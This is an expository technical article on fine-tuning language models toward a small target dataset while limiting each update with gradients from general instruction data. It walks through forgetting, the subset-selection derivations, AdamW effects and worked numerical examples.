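# Fine-tuning toward a target within limits set by general training data

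## Fine-tuning, forgetting and two kinds of training data

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to produce a particular behaviour, such as answering questions or writing summaries of a certain length. Examples of exactly that behaviour tend to be scarce, because someone has to write or check each one. Broad collections of instructions and answers are cheap and plentiful, but only part of their content is relevant to the behaviour developers want.

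*Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to use both kinds of data. The few examples of the wanted behaviour, the *target data*, determine where the model should move, and the broad collection, the *general data*, limits how it may move there. "Dr." stands for "data-regularized". Regularizing training means constraining it so that the model does not fit its examples too closely. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, its first and largest round of training. Whether such a limit helps depends on what goes wrong without it, and fine-tuning on a few examples can go wrong in two different ways.

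### What one training step does

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers; even a small model has about a billion. Training changes the parameters to improve the probabilities.

"Better" here means a lower *loss*. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The loss on an example is the average over its tokens. Researchers often report the exponential of this average, called *perplexity*, because it is easier to picture. A perplexity of 6 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as an even choice among six tokens.

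The *gradient* is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter alone goes up a little. Moving all the parameters the opposite way lowers the loss, at least over a short distance, so a training step has the form

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t u_t$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters at step $t$. The *update* $u_t$ is the direction of the step, in the simplest case just the gradient. The *learning rate* $\eta_t$ is a small positive number that scales the step.

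Computing the gradient over a whole data set at every step would waste computation, so training uses a small portion of the data at each step. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a *batch* as the examples used in one iteration and an *epoch* as one full pass over the training set. The average gradient of a batch is only an estimate of the average gradient of the data the batch was drawn from. Sampling errors largely cancel in a batch of many varied examples, but with only one or two examples, the step goes partly in a direction specific to them.

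Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, applies these steps to pairs of a prompt and a good response. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter illustrates the effect with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common in its data. After fine-tuning on instructions and responses, it gives the answer. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but trainers usually count only the tokens of the response, so that the model does not learn to predict what users type. They also take smaller steps, which suit the smaller data sets and a starting point that is already good. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate was 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

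### Sixteen summaries and twenty thousand instructions

For example, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, to summarize chat conversations. The target data were 16 examples from SAMSum, a collection of dialogues with short summaries written by people. The general data were about 20,800 examples from Alpaca, a collection of single instructions with responses. At eight Alpaca examples per step, one epoch took about 2,600 steps. They tested the model on another 500 SAMSum dialogues that were kept out of training.

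A developer could train on Alpaca alone, following the average gradient of each general batch, which Hu and colleagues call the Full-Training Update. The developer could also train on the 16 summaries alone, following the average gradient of the target batch, which they call the Target-Only Update. Their methods fall between these two. At each step, they look for the update closest to the target gradient within the limits set by the general batch.

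Hu and colleagues trained one model on only the 16 target dialogues and another on only Alpaca. Both runs had the same number of steps and used LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The target-only run went through its 16 dialogues hundreds of times. Its perplexity on the 500 unseen dialogues ended at about 290, against 5.7 for the Alpaca run. Yet its summaries were better, scoring 30.9 against 22.4 on Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with the human summary.

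Hu and colleagues explain this by style. The prompt already contains the content of a summary, so the model only has to learn to be brief, which a handful of examples can teach in the first few steps. That style survives when the model picks its likeliest token each time, even after its probabilities for unseen summaries have become very poor. The advantage disappears when the answer is not in the prompt. With 16 trivia-style questions from Natural Questions as the target and a larger set of TriviaQA questions as the general data, the target-only run scored 7.0 and the general run 12.7 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Training on a tiny target set can therefore work, depending on whether the examples can teach what the task needs.

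### Overfitting and forgetting

The perplexity of 290 reflects *overfitting*, in which the loss on the training examples keeps falling while the loss on unseen target examples rises. A common remedy is early stopping, which ends training when the loss on unseen examples starts to rise. In the SAMSum case, Hu and colleagues also stopped the target-only run after 50 steps, near its best point. That lowered the perplexity to about 12, still twice the figure for Alpaca alone.

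Training on sixteen examples does not always lead to bad overfitting, though. In another of their cases, the target was TyDi QA, in which the model answers questions in many languages from a given passage. The target-only run ended with a perplexity of 1.85 on unseen questions, compared with 3.50 for the run on general data, a broad mixture of instructions.

*Forgetting* is the loss, through further training, of abilities or behaviour the model already had. *Retention* is how much of them remains. Measuring either requires testing those abilities and behaviours before and after the training. Tests on unseen SAMSum dialogues cannot detect forgetting, because a model might summarize new dialogues perfectly and still have become worse at arithmetic, at French, or at declining to help with a crime.

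A model can forget during fine-tuning without overfitting. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as ten. The researchers then tested the models on new hands, both under that rule and under a changed rule in which the three cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. The loss on new hands under the training rule kept falling, so there was no overfitting, but performance under the changed rule peaked early and then declined. In one run, accuracy under the training rule rose from about 25% to 76% between two checkpoints while accuracy under the changed rule fell from about 16% to 5%, a decline that tests under the training rule alone would have missed.

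The models had picked up part of the lost skill earlier in the same run, so this kind of forgetting might be unusual. But Jin and colleagues also found losses relative to the model they started from. After they fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on worked reasoning problems, its average score rose on mathematics benchmarks but fell on a set of other tests, including instruction following, truthfulness and safety.

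More target data would reduce overfitting, because it improves the gradient estimate and reduces memorization. It may not reduce forgetting, because a hundred thousand dialogue summaries still provide no practice in arithmetic, and they allow many more training steps away from the starting model.

A single score may reflect both failures. In the Natural Questions case, the target-only run scored 9.3 after 50 steps and 7.0 after the full run. Hu and colleagues suggest that memorizing the 16 examples erodes knowledge the questions depend on. If so, the model was forgetting facts from pretraining, and this lowered its score on the target's own test. The scores alone are not enough to confirm this, because they do not show which facts the model could supply before fine-tuning.

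Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measure forgetting by asking a model the same multiple-choice questions before and after training and counting the answers that go from right to wrong. An average score would hide many of these losses because a newly learned fact offsets a lost one, even though learning about one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They count changes from wrong to right separately, because fine-tuning can also improve old abilities. They also subtract the changes expected from chance. If a model guessed independently before and after training on two-option questions, a quarter of its answers would, on average, go from right to wrong even though it had no knowledge to forget.

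Fine-tuning can make a model lose more than facts. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as any systematic drift from the starting model that harms its abilities, its default behaviour or its reliability in carrying out instructions. In their example, a large Qwen model fine-tuned on legal data held steady on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following, but its robustness across languages dropped by 16.4%. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics problems weakened a model's safety guardrails, though nothing in such problems conflicts with them. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that their wider definition requires a judgement about what was worth keeping, because some drift is a matter of taste or depends on the application.

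A model whose score drops after fine-tuning may still contain the knowledge being tested. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialized for programming that could answer a question about a US president but then ran on into code, which made the answer hard to extract. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that pretrained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences made after deleting some of its rules. The old behaviour faded quickly, but the internal representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. Behaviour is what matters to users, but the difference matters to developers because suppressed knowledge may be easier to restore than erased knowledge.

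Hu and colleagues designed their framework so that general data would prevent "overfitting to the scarce target objective". Their supervised fine-tuning experiments therefore measure success on unseen target examples, or on benchmarks of the same skill as the target. Good results on these tests show that general data can help a model generalize from scarce target data, but not that the model keeps its other abilities. It might well keep them, since limiting the updates could also limit the damage, but supporting that claim would require tests of retention.

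### Two meanings of "SFT"

The term "standard SFT" is confusing for anyone comparing this framework with research on forgetting. Hu and colleagues use it to mean training on the general data, which in the SAMSum case is the run on Alpaca, the most constrained end of the range. This is consistent with how the RLHF Book and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) use SFT, as the instruction-following stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

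Many papers on forgetting use "SFT" to mean training directly on a narrow task. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, it means training on the card game. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) uses the term for training an already instruction-tuned model on scientific question answering, and reports that SFT learns the task faster than reinforcement learning but loses more of the model's earlier abilities. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise describes SFT as adapting a model to specific downstream tasks. All of this training corresponds to the framework's Target-Only Update, the unconstrained end, usually with far more than 16 examples.

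So the finding that "SFT forgets" is mostly about following the target alone, which is at the opposite end of the range from the Full-Training Update. But training on general data also moves the model away from where it started. Harmon and colleagues compared models before and after general instruction tuning and found low to moderate forgetting, worst in questions about culture and factual knowledge, along with gains in mathematics. Thede and colleagues fine-tuned on mixtures in which half the examples were general and half legal or medical, and saw substantial drift.

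### Three meanings of "general"

"General" is equally ambiguous. It can refer to the *pretraining data*, the huge body of text from which the model learned its languages and gained its knowledge of the world. Harmon and colleagues implicitly use this sense when they ask whether post-training erodes broad world knowledge.

In Hu and colleagues' framework, "general" refers to the *general fine-tuning data*, such as the 20,800 Alpaca examples, which are a tiny and rather particular sample of what a model can do. A data set counts as general because of its role beside the target data, and it need not be broad. TriviaQA, which contains only trivia questions, serves as the general data in one of the experiments. Another pool, drawn from the Tulu 3 instruction mixture, is about 36% mathematics and only about 3% examples of following precise instructions.

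Finally, the *starting model's behaviour* is everything the model does before the new round of fine-tuning begins. It comes from pretraining and earlier post-training, including any safety training. Forgetting is measured against this baseline, but neither of the two kinds of data fully records it. For example, a model may refuse a request because of a training stage whose examples appear in neither the pretraining text nor Alpaca.

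Methods against forgetting differ in which of these they use. Sabbaghi and colleagues describe rehearsal, which mixes some of the earlier training data into the new training, and penalties that keep a model from drifting too far. Rehearsal needs the old data, which developers often lack when they have downloaded someone else's model. A penalty on drift in the model's outputs needs only the starting model for comparison. The framework of Hu and colleagues needs neither the old data nor the starting model for comparison. It computes its limits from the gradients of whatever general fine-tuning data the developer has.

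## How general data limit an update, and the two ends of the range

Hu and colleagues apply their limits at each training step. Each step begins with two batches, $n$ examples from the general data and $m$ from the target data. In their supervised fine-tuning experiments, $n$ was 8 and $m$ was 1, so each step in training a model to summarize dialogues used eight Alpaca instructions and one of the sixteen SAMSum dialogues.

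The general batch determines the *feasible set* $U_t$, which contains every update the model may make at step $t$. Its raw material is the gradients of the $n$ general examples at the current parameters. The smallest feasible set holds only their average, and larger ones hold the averages of various subsets. The target batch then serves to choose among these updates. Ideally, the choice would be the update after which the target loss is lowest:

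$$u_t = \arg\min_{u \in U_t} \mathcal{L}_\star(\theta_t - \eta_t u)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_\star$ is the average loss over all data of the target kind, such as all chat dialogues rather than only the sixteen at hand. "arg min" means the $u$ that gives the smallest value.

The target batch is not used to build the feasible set. If it were, the quirks of a single dialogue could both add a direction to the set and cause that direction to be selected, so the limit would give little protection against those quirks.

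The feasible set changes at every step. Eight instructions about recipes and grammar may provide no direction that makes summaries shorter, while the next eight may provide a good one. The set also depends on the model, because the gradients do. An instruction that the model already answers well usually has a small gradient, so it moves the model little.

### From the target loss to the nearest update

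Nobody can compute $\mathcal{L}_\star$ exactly, since that would take an unlimited supply of target examples. Even estimating it for each candidate would mean running the model again at each new set of parameters. Hu and colleagues therefore work with an upper bound on the loss after the step. They assume that the target loss is *smooth*, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance the parameters move. The constant $\beta$ measures how sharply the loss can curve. It follows that the drop in the loss satisfies

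$$\mathcal{L}_\star(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}_\star(\theta_t - \eta_t u) \ge \eta_t \left( \langle g_\star, u \rangle - \tfrac{1}{2} \beta \eta_t \|u\|^2 \right)$$

where $g_\star$ is the true target gradient. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and $\|u\|^2$ is the squared length of $u$. Multiplied by $\eta_t$, the inner product is the drop that the step would bring if the loss were a straight slope, and the other term is the most that curvature can take back. Maximizing the right-hand side gives the update with the best guaranteed result, which is not always the one with the best actual result.

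The true gradient $g_\star$ is unknown, so Hu and colleagues replace it with $\hat g_\star$, the average gradient of the target batch. The guarantee then no longer holds, because the estimate may rest on a single dialogue. Every step also draws from the same sixteen dialogues, so a larger batch would bring the estimate closer to their average gradient but would add no information about other dialogues.

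The factor $\eta_t$ outside the brackets is the same for every candidate, so only the expression inside them matters. With $\hat g_\star$ in place of $g_\star$, it serves as a score to maximize. Writing $c$ for $1/(\beta \eta_t)$ and completing the square turns the score into a distance:

$$\langle \hat g_\star, u \rangle - \frac{\|u\|^2}{2c} = \frac{1}{2c}\left( c^2 \|\hat g_\star\|^2 - \| u - c\,\hat g_\star \|^2 \right)$$

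On the right, only the last term depends on $u$. The best feasible update is therefore the one nearest to $c\,\hat g_\star$, which is the target gradient stretched or shrunk by a factor that depends on the step size. With $\eta_t = 1/\beta$ the factor is 1, and the working rule is to take the feasible update nearest to the target gradient:

$$u_t = \arg\min_{u \in U_t} \|u - \hat g_\star\|^2$$

In geometry this is the *projection* of the target gradient onto the feasible set.

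Suppose a model has two parameters. Three general examples, A, B and C, have gradients (2, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 6), and the target gradient is (1, 2). The feasible updates are the averages of two general examples' gradients.

| Examples averaged | Update | Inner product with target gradient | Squared distance from target gradient | Score at $\eta_t = 1/\beta$ | Score at $\eta_t = 1/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
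| A and B | (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| A and C | (3, 3) | 9 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| B and C | (3, 4) | 11 | 8 | −1.5 | 4.75 |

At a step size of $1/\beta$, the best choice is A and B, the nearest update. B and C have a much larger inner product with the target gradient, but their average is so long that the step might overshoot. Their score is negative, so the bound allows the loss to rise. At half that step size, there is less danger of overshooting, and B and C become the best choice.

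The "nearest update" rule applies only when the step size is $1/\beta$. In the question-answering experiments, the learning rate rose during a short warm-up and then fell steadily, so it could not equal $1/\beta$ throughout for any fixed $\beta$. As the step size shrinks, the length of the update matters less, and in the limit only its inner product with the target gradient matters. The experiments rank the general examples by their inner products with the target gradient, which is closer to this small-step case than to an exact projection.

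With a short list of candidates, a tiny change in the target gradient can also switch the choice between two updates that are almost equally near the gradient.

### AdamW changes the chosen update

The derivation assumes that the parameters move along $u_t$ itself. In the experiments, Hu and colleagues pass $u_t$ to AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, which transforms it first. AdamW keeps a running average of the updates it receives and another of their squares, separately for each parameter. It then moves the parameters along

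$$\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

where $\hat m_t$ is the average of the updates, $\hat v_t$ is the average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters whose gradients are usually small get a relative boost.

This loosens the limit in practice. With the settings Hu and colleagues used for question answering, the newest update makes up only a tenth of the running average. Most of the movement at any step therefore comes from updates that met the limits set by earlier batches. AdamW then rescales each entry of the average separately, so the resulting step may fall outside the current feasible set.

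The rescaling can also change which candidate is best. In the example above, if AdamW cut the first entry to a third and the second to a half, the average of B and C would become (1, 2), which is the target gradient. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) makes the general point that a training example's value depends on the update the optimizer makes from it, so the value should be computed after the optimizer's transformation.

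Hu and colleagues sketch a correction but leave it for future work. If AdamW's averages stay frozen within a step, the rescaling becomes multiplication by a fixed diagonal matrix $P_t$, and the rule becomes to minimize $\|P_t u - \hat g_\star\|^2$. Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-then-Weight*, built a method of this kind. It first picks a few general examples and then gives each a weight $w_i \ge 0$, aiming to minimize

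$$\left\| \hat g_\star - P_t \Big( \sum_i w_i g_i \Big) \right\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of general example $i$ and the $\lambda$ term discourages large weights. They take the rescaling from the previous step, on the grounds that AdamW's average of squares changes slowly.

They also trained Llama-3.2-1B for TyDi QA to test how much the rescaling matters. When they only selected examples and weighted them equally, final F1 was 47.0 with raw gradients and 46.9 with rescaled ones. When they also fitted the weights, it was 45.7 with raw gradients and 48.7 with rescaled ones, though the raw runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 5.3 points) that this gap is uncertain. Hu and colleagues weight the selected examples equally, so ignoring AdamW probably does little harm, at least on a task like this one. Matching the rule to the optimizer is also not always best. In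 pretraining experiments, Fan and colleagues found that scores based on AdamW's rescaling worked best even when they trained the model with Muon, a different optimizer.

### The two ends

At the most constrained end, the feasible set has a single member, the average gradient of the general batch:

$$U_t = \{\hat g_{\mathrm{tr}}\}, \qquad \hat g_{\mathrm{tr}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

With only one candidate, the step is the Full-Training Update, which is exactly SFT on the general data. The target batch has no influence, even if its gradient points the opposite way and the step makes the model worse at the target. The approximations above don't matter, because every rule selects the same candidate.

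At the other end, every direction is feasible. With $d$ parameters, $U_t = \mathbb{R}^d$, and the point nearest to the target gradient is the target gradient itself, so $u_t = \hat g_\star$. This Target-Only Update is gradient descent on the target batch, and the general batch has no influence. The quadratic bound does matter here, because without it the solution to the original unconstrained problem would be the parameters with the lowest target loss, however far away they are. The bound penalizes long moves, so the solution is an ordinary gradient step instead.

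AdamW cannot change the choice of direction at the general end, where there is only one candidate, but it can at the target end. Minimizing $\|P_t u - \hat g_\star\|^2$ over all directions gives $u = P_t^{-1} \hat g_\star$, which AdamW would rescale to $\hat g_\star$. The target-only runs instead pass $\hat g_\star$ to AdamW, which is the usual way to train on a data set but differs from the corrected rule.

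Neither end of the range is better in general. On TyDi QA, Hu and colleagues' target-only run reached an F1 score of 51.8 after the full number of steps, while their run on a broad instruction mixture reached 4.9. They also used the same mixture with questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension data set, but removed the passages so that the model had to answer from memory. The target-only run scored 5.5 and the run on the mixture scored 9.0. The results on SAMSum and Natural Questions differ in the same way.

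### Choosing data and constraining updates

Most earlier work describes this operation as data selection. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026), for instance, looks for the subset of a training batch whose update most reduces the loss on a validation batch, which corresponds to the target batch here. In the two-parameter example, choosing examples A and B is the same as choosing the update (2, 1). One can describe the operation as using the target data to select useful general examples, or as using the general examples to restrict how the model may move toward the target.

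Some methods take the wanted direction from the training set itself rather than from separate target data. The survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) describes methods such as CRAIG and GradMatch, which save computation by looking for a small set of training examples whose combined gradient reproduces that of the whole set. In the framework of Hu and colleagues, the direction comes from separate target data, so the general data may be unable to reproduce it.

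Even if the two descriptions are equivalent, one reason to prefer the one about constraints is that it covers more cases. If different layers of a model drew on different general examples, no single choice of examples would produce the combined update. The Target-Only Update is also hard to describe as a selection of general data, because it uses none.

Treating the general data as a constraint also helps explain why matching the target gradient more closely can be harmful. Wang and colleagues tried allowing negative weights, so that the model could step away from some general examples. This should improve the match, but in a preliminary run training diverged within a few hundred steps. They explain that many of the gradients are nearly parallel, so the fit subtracts large vectors from one another to reproduce small details of the target gradient. Negative weights greatly enlarge the feasible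 set of updates. Because the target gradient is only an estimate from a few examples, a set large enough to match it closely can match its errors too.

The equivalence holds most cleanly for methods that make a new choice at every step. Other methods use the target data once, before training, to filter the general data. Each later step then has only one feasible update, the average over a batch from the filtered data. Because the target data influenced that update through the filtering, these methods break the rule that the feasible set must not depend on the target.

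### Limits that ignore the data

Developers already constrain fine-tuning without a second data set. *Weight decay* shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step, which favours small values regardless of what the examples contain. LoRA adds to each weight matrix a product $BA$ of two small matrices, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. With $r = 8$, as in the LoRA question-answering runs of Hu and colleagues, a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix gets about 33,000 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million. The restriction has the same form whether the training text is chat summaries or legal opinions.

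LoRA permits any change of low enough rank, including changes that help only with the sixteen target dialogues. A feasible set built from general data is more specific, because it restricts the model to directions that would improve its predictions on some mixture of the current general examples.

The target-only runs show that this gap matters, because restricting the number of trainable parameters this severely was not enough to prevent overfitting. On all four question-answering targets, the LoRA runs ended with higher perplexity on unseen examples than runs that trained every parameter (about 290 against 62 on SAMSum, and 463 against 109 on SQuAD). The LoRA runs had a learning rate ten times higher, so the comparison cannot show that LoRA makes overfitting worse.

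LoRA and weight decay need no general data, so a badly chosen general set cannot harm them. They are also easy to combine with limits set by general data. When Hu and colleagues use LoRA, they compute the general and target gradients for the adapter parameters alone, so both restrictions apply at once. They set weight decay to zero in the question-answering experiments.

Limits can also come from the starting model. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) discusses penalties that keep the parameters close to their pretrained values. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) introduces Subspace Tuning, which relies on the fact that a weight matrix amplifies some directions in its input far more than others. It blocks changes along the most amplified directions and confines learning to the least amplified, protecting up to 99% of the subspace.

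These methods use the starting weights to decide what to protect. The feasible set of Hu and colleagues depends on the model's current weights. It restricts the direction of each step but not the total distance from the starting weights, so thousands of permitted steps can add up to a large change.

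## Updates between the two ends

The feasible sets between the Full-Training Update and the Target-Only Update have more than one member but still exclude most directions. The simplest way to build one is to train the model on only some of the general examples in each batch.

### Averaging a chosen subset

The *Global Subset Update* averages the gradients of $k$ of the $n$ general examples and uses that average for the whole model. Its feasible set holds every such average:

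$$U_t^{\mathrm{glob}}(k) = \Big\{ g_S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} g_i \;:\; |S| = k \Big\}$$

where $S$ is a subset of $k$ general examples. Hu and colleagues usually kept 4 of 8 examples, which allows 70 different subsets. If $k = n$, there is only one subset, the whole batch, and the result is the Full-Training Update.

The target gradient then picks the subset whose average lies nearest to it. Expanding the squared distance shows what this choice depends on:

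$$\|g_S - \hat g_\star\|^2 = \|\hat g_\star\|^2 - 2\langle g_S, \hat g_\star\rangle + \|g_S\|^2$$

The first term is the same for every subset. The second subtracts the *alignment term*, which is twice the average *alignment score* of the chosen examples. The alignment score of example $i$ is the inner product of its gradient with the target gradient:

$$s_i = \langle g_i, \hat g_\star\rangle$$

It is large when training on that example would also lower the target loss. The third term is the *redundancy penalty*:

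$$\|g_S\|^2 = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} \langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

The penalty grows when the chosen gradients point the same way, because their average is then long and may overshoot. Its sum also includes each gradient's product with itself, so it penalizes examples with long gradients even if they have nothing in common with the rest.

Suppose a model has two parameters and a batch has four general examples with gradients (4, 0), (2, 3), (−1, −1) and (−1, 2). The target gradient is (−3, 1.5), and $k = 2$. The Full-Training Update is (1, 1), at a squared distance of 16.25 from the target gradient. Its inner product with the target gradient is −1.5, so a small step along it would increase the target loss. The six possible pairs compare as follows.

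| Examples | Update | Alignment term | Redundancy penalty | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (3, 1.5) | −13.5 | 11.25 | 36 |
| 1 and 3 | (1.5, −0.5) | −10.5 | 2.5 | 24.25 |
| 1 and 4 | (1.5, 1) | −6 | 3.25 | 20.5 |
| 2 and 3 | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 2 and 4 | (0.5, 2.5) | 4.5 | 6.5 | 13.25 |
| 3 and 4 | (−1, 0.5) | 7.5 | 1.25 | 5 |

Examples 3 and 4 are the best pair. Their average points exactly along the target gradient but is a third as long, so the remaining distance of 5 comes entirely from the difference in length. A step using this average would, however, slightly raise the average loss on the four general examples. The redundancy penalty decides between the pairs that contain example 2. Example 4 has a higher alignment score than example 3, but examples 2 and 4 both push the second parameter hard in the same direction, so their average is farther from the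 target gradient than the average of examples 2 and 3.

A larger subset does not necessarily allow an update closer to the target. With $k = 1$, the best choice is example 4, at a squared distance of 4.25, which is nearer than any pair. With $k = 3$, the best choice is examples 2, 3 and 4, at a squared distance of about 9. This can happen because an average of two gradients is generally not an average of three, so the feasible sets for different values of $k$ do not nest inside one another.

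### Selection rules

The alignment scores are easy to use because each belongs to one example. The redundancy penalty depends on which examples are selected together, so finding the best subset requires comparing whole subsets. A computer can check 70 subsets, but larger batches have too many to check. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps 64 of 128 examples at each step, which allows about $2.4 \times 10^{37}$ subsets.

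The approximation that requires the least compute is *top-k* selection, which keeps the $k$ examples with the highest alignment scores without accounting for redundancy. The four scores in the example are −12, −1.5, 1.5 and 6, so top-k with $k = 2$ picks examples 3 and 4, which are the best pair. With $k = 3$, it would also pick example 2, even though its score is negative.

*Thresholding* avoids this by keeping every example whose score exceeds a fixed value, however many there are. Zero is a natural threshold because a small enough step on an example with a negative score would raise the target loss. Hu and colleagues used this rule in their reinforcement learning experiments, where the candidates were the model's own responses. They averaged over the remaining responses, and when none remained for some part of the model, they gave that part a zero gradient at that step.

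*Greedy* selection accounts for redundancy. It starts with the best example and repeatedly adds whichever one improves the full objective most, given the examples already chosen. This may not find the best subset, but it can come very close. On batches small enough to search exhaustively, Chen and colleagues found that greedy selection achieved 99.99% of the best possible value on average and never less than 99.6%. Their objective differs somewhat because they also fit a weight for each chosen example.

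Researchers used rules like these before anyone described them as limits on an update. *LESS* (2024) selects data once, before training. It uses gradients to estimate how much each example in a large instruction collection would influence the loss on the target task, and keeps the top 5%. Training on that 5% often gave better results than training on the whole collection, and beat training on a random 5% by 2 to 5 points. The method was better at finding examples that required the same kind of reasoning as the target than simpler methods, which tended to pick examples with a similar topic or wording. Data selected with one model's gradients also helped other models, so an example's usefulness for a target doesn't depend entirely on the model being trained.

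*GREATS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) selects training data again at every step, so its choices can respond to what the model learns, unlike a selection made before training. It predicts how much a subset would improve the model using a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss by its slope and curvature, and builds the subset greedily. The Global Subset Update with top-k selection is a simplified version of GREATS that uses only the slope.

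Leaving out the redundancy penalty seems to have made little difference in the question-answering experiments. Hu and colleagues report that the greedy method from GREATS picked nearly the same subsets as top-k, so they used top-k throughout their supervised fine-tuning. One possible reason is that the penalty matters less as the step size shrinks, and at learning rates of 0.0001 or less it may have been too small to change many choices. They also point out that GREATS tested how accurately the penalty predicted changes in the loss, but did not compare models trained with and without it.

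Redundancy matters more when the choice is among whole data sets, because two commercial collections of, say, mathematics problems are more likely to duplicate each other than eight examples drawn at random from a varied pool. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* considers developers who must decide which data sets to pay for. Alignment scores were a reasonable but incomplete guide, because a model may learn the same thing from several relevant data sets. A method that weights the data sets to account for both alignment and overlap consistently chose better combinations.

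All these rules depend on where the target gradient comes from. Methods such as CRAIG and GradMatch, which try to reproduce the gradient of the training data, compare each example with an average that includes it. Chen and colleagues show that this gives every example credit for its own random quirks, so the selection favours noisy examples. It also means that these methods can at best reproduce the full batch. Chen and colleagues instead compare each example with the average of the others. The Global Subset Update doesn't have this problem, because its target examples are not among the candidates.

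### A separate subset for each layer

A general example may be useful for one part of a model and useless for another. The *Group-Wise Subset Update* therefore divides the parameters into $P$ groups and lets each group average its own subset of examples. Writing $g_i^{(p)}$ for the entries of example $i$'s gradient that belong to group $p$, the feasible set is

$$U_t^{\mathrm{grp}}(k) = U_t^{(1)}(k) \times \dots \times U_t^{(P)}(k), \qquad U_t^{(p)}(k) = \Big\{ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} g_i^{(p)} \;:\; |S| = k \Big\}$$

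The product sign means that any subset for one group can be combined with any subset for another. Using the same subset for every group gives a Global Subset Update, so the group-wise set contains every Global Subset Update. When $k = n$, the only possible subset is the whole batch, and averaging it in each group again gives the Full-Training Update.

In the *Layer-Wise Subset Update*, each group is a single layer, here meaning one weight matrix. Llama-3.2-1B has a stack of 16 *transformer blocks* with seven such matrices each, 112 in total. LoRA attaches two small trainable matrices to each of them, and Hu and colleagues selected a subset separately for each of these 224 matrices. They also tested two coarser divisions, with one subset per block or one per half-block. Normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the model at a stable scale, are not part of the selection. When they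 are trained at all, they receive the plain average of the general gradients. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, another model that Hu and colleagues trained, these layers hold less than 0.01% of the parameters.

Giving each layer a choice multiplies the number of possible updates enormously. With 70 subsets for each of 224 matrices, there are up to $70^{224}$ combinations, or about $10^{413}$. Nobody has to search them, because a squared distance is a sum over parameters and therefore also a sum over groups:

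$$\|u - \hat g_\star\|^2 = \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big\|u^{(p)} - \hat g_\star^{(p)}\big\|^2$$

A choice in one group changes only that group's term and does not restrict the choices in other groups. Minimizing each term therefore minimizes the total, and the search splits into 224 separate searches, each among 70 subsets. The selection rules also carry over, except that each layer ranks the examples by its own score, $s_i^{(p)} = \langle g_i^{(p)}, \hat g_\star^{(p)}\rangle$.

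In the two-parameter example, let each parameter be a layer. In the first layer, the four general gradients have entries 4, 2, −1 and −1, and the target entry is −3. Examples 3 and 4 have the closest average, −1. In the second layer, the entries are 0, 3, −1 and 2, and the target entry is 1.5, which is the average of examples 1 and 2. The combined update is (−1, 1.5). Its squared distance from the target is 4, compared with 5 for the best global pair. All the remaining distance is in the first layer, where no general example has an entry below −1.

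Top-k selection doesn't find this update. In the second layer, the alignment scores are 0, 4.5, −1.5 and 3, so it selects examples 2 and 4. Their average, 2.5, overshoots the target entry of 1.5 because top-k selection leaves out the redundancy penalty. The combined update (−1, 2.5) has a squared distance of 5, no better than the global pair. Greedy selection does better but still misses the best pair. It starts with example 4, whose entry of 2 is the nearest to 1.5, and then adds example 1, which brings the average to 1.

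| Update | Result | Squared distance | Inner product with target gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Training | (1, 1) | 16.25 | −1.5 |
| Global Subset, best pair | (−1, 0.5) | 5 | 3.75 |
| Layer-Wise Subset, top-k | (−1, 2.5) | 5 | 6.75 |
| Layer-Wise Subset, greedy | (−1, 1) | 4.25 | 4.5 |
| Layer-Wise Subset, best choice | (−1, 1.5) | 4 | 5.25 |
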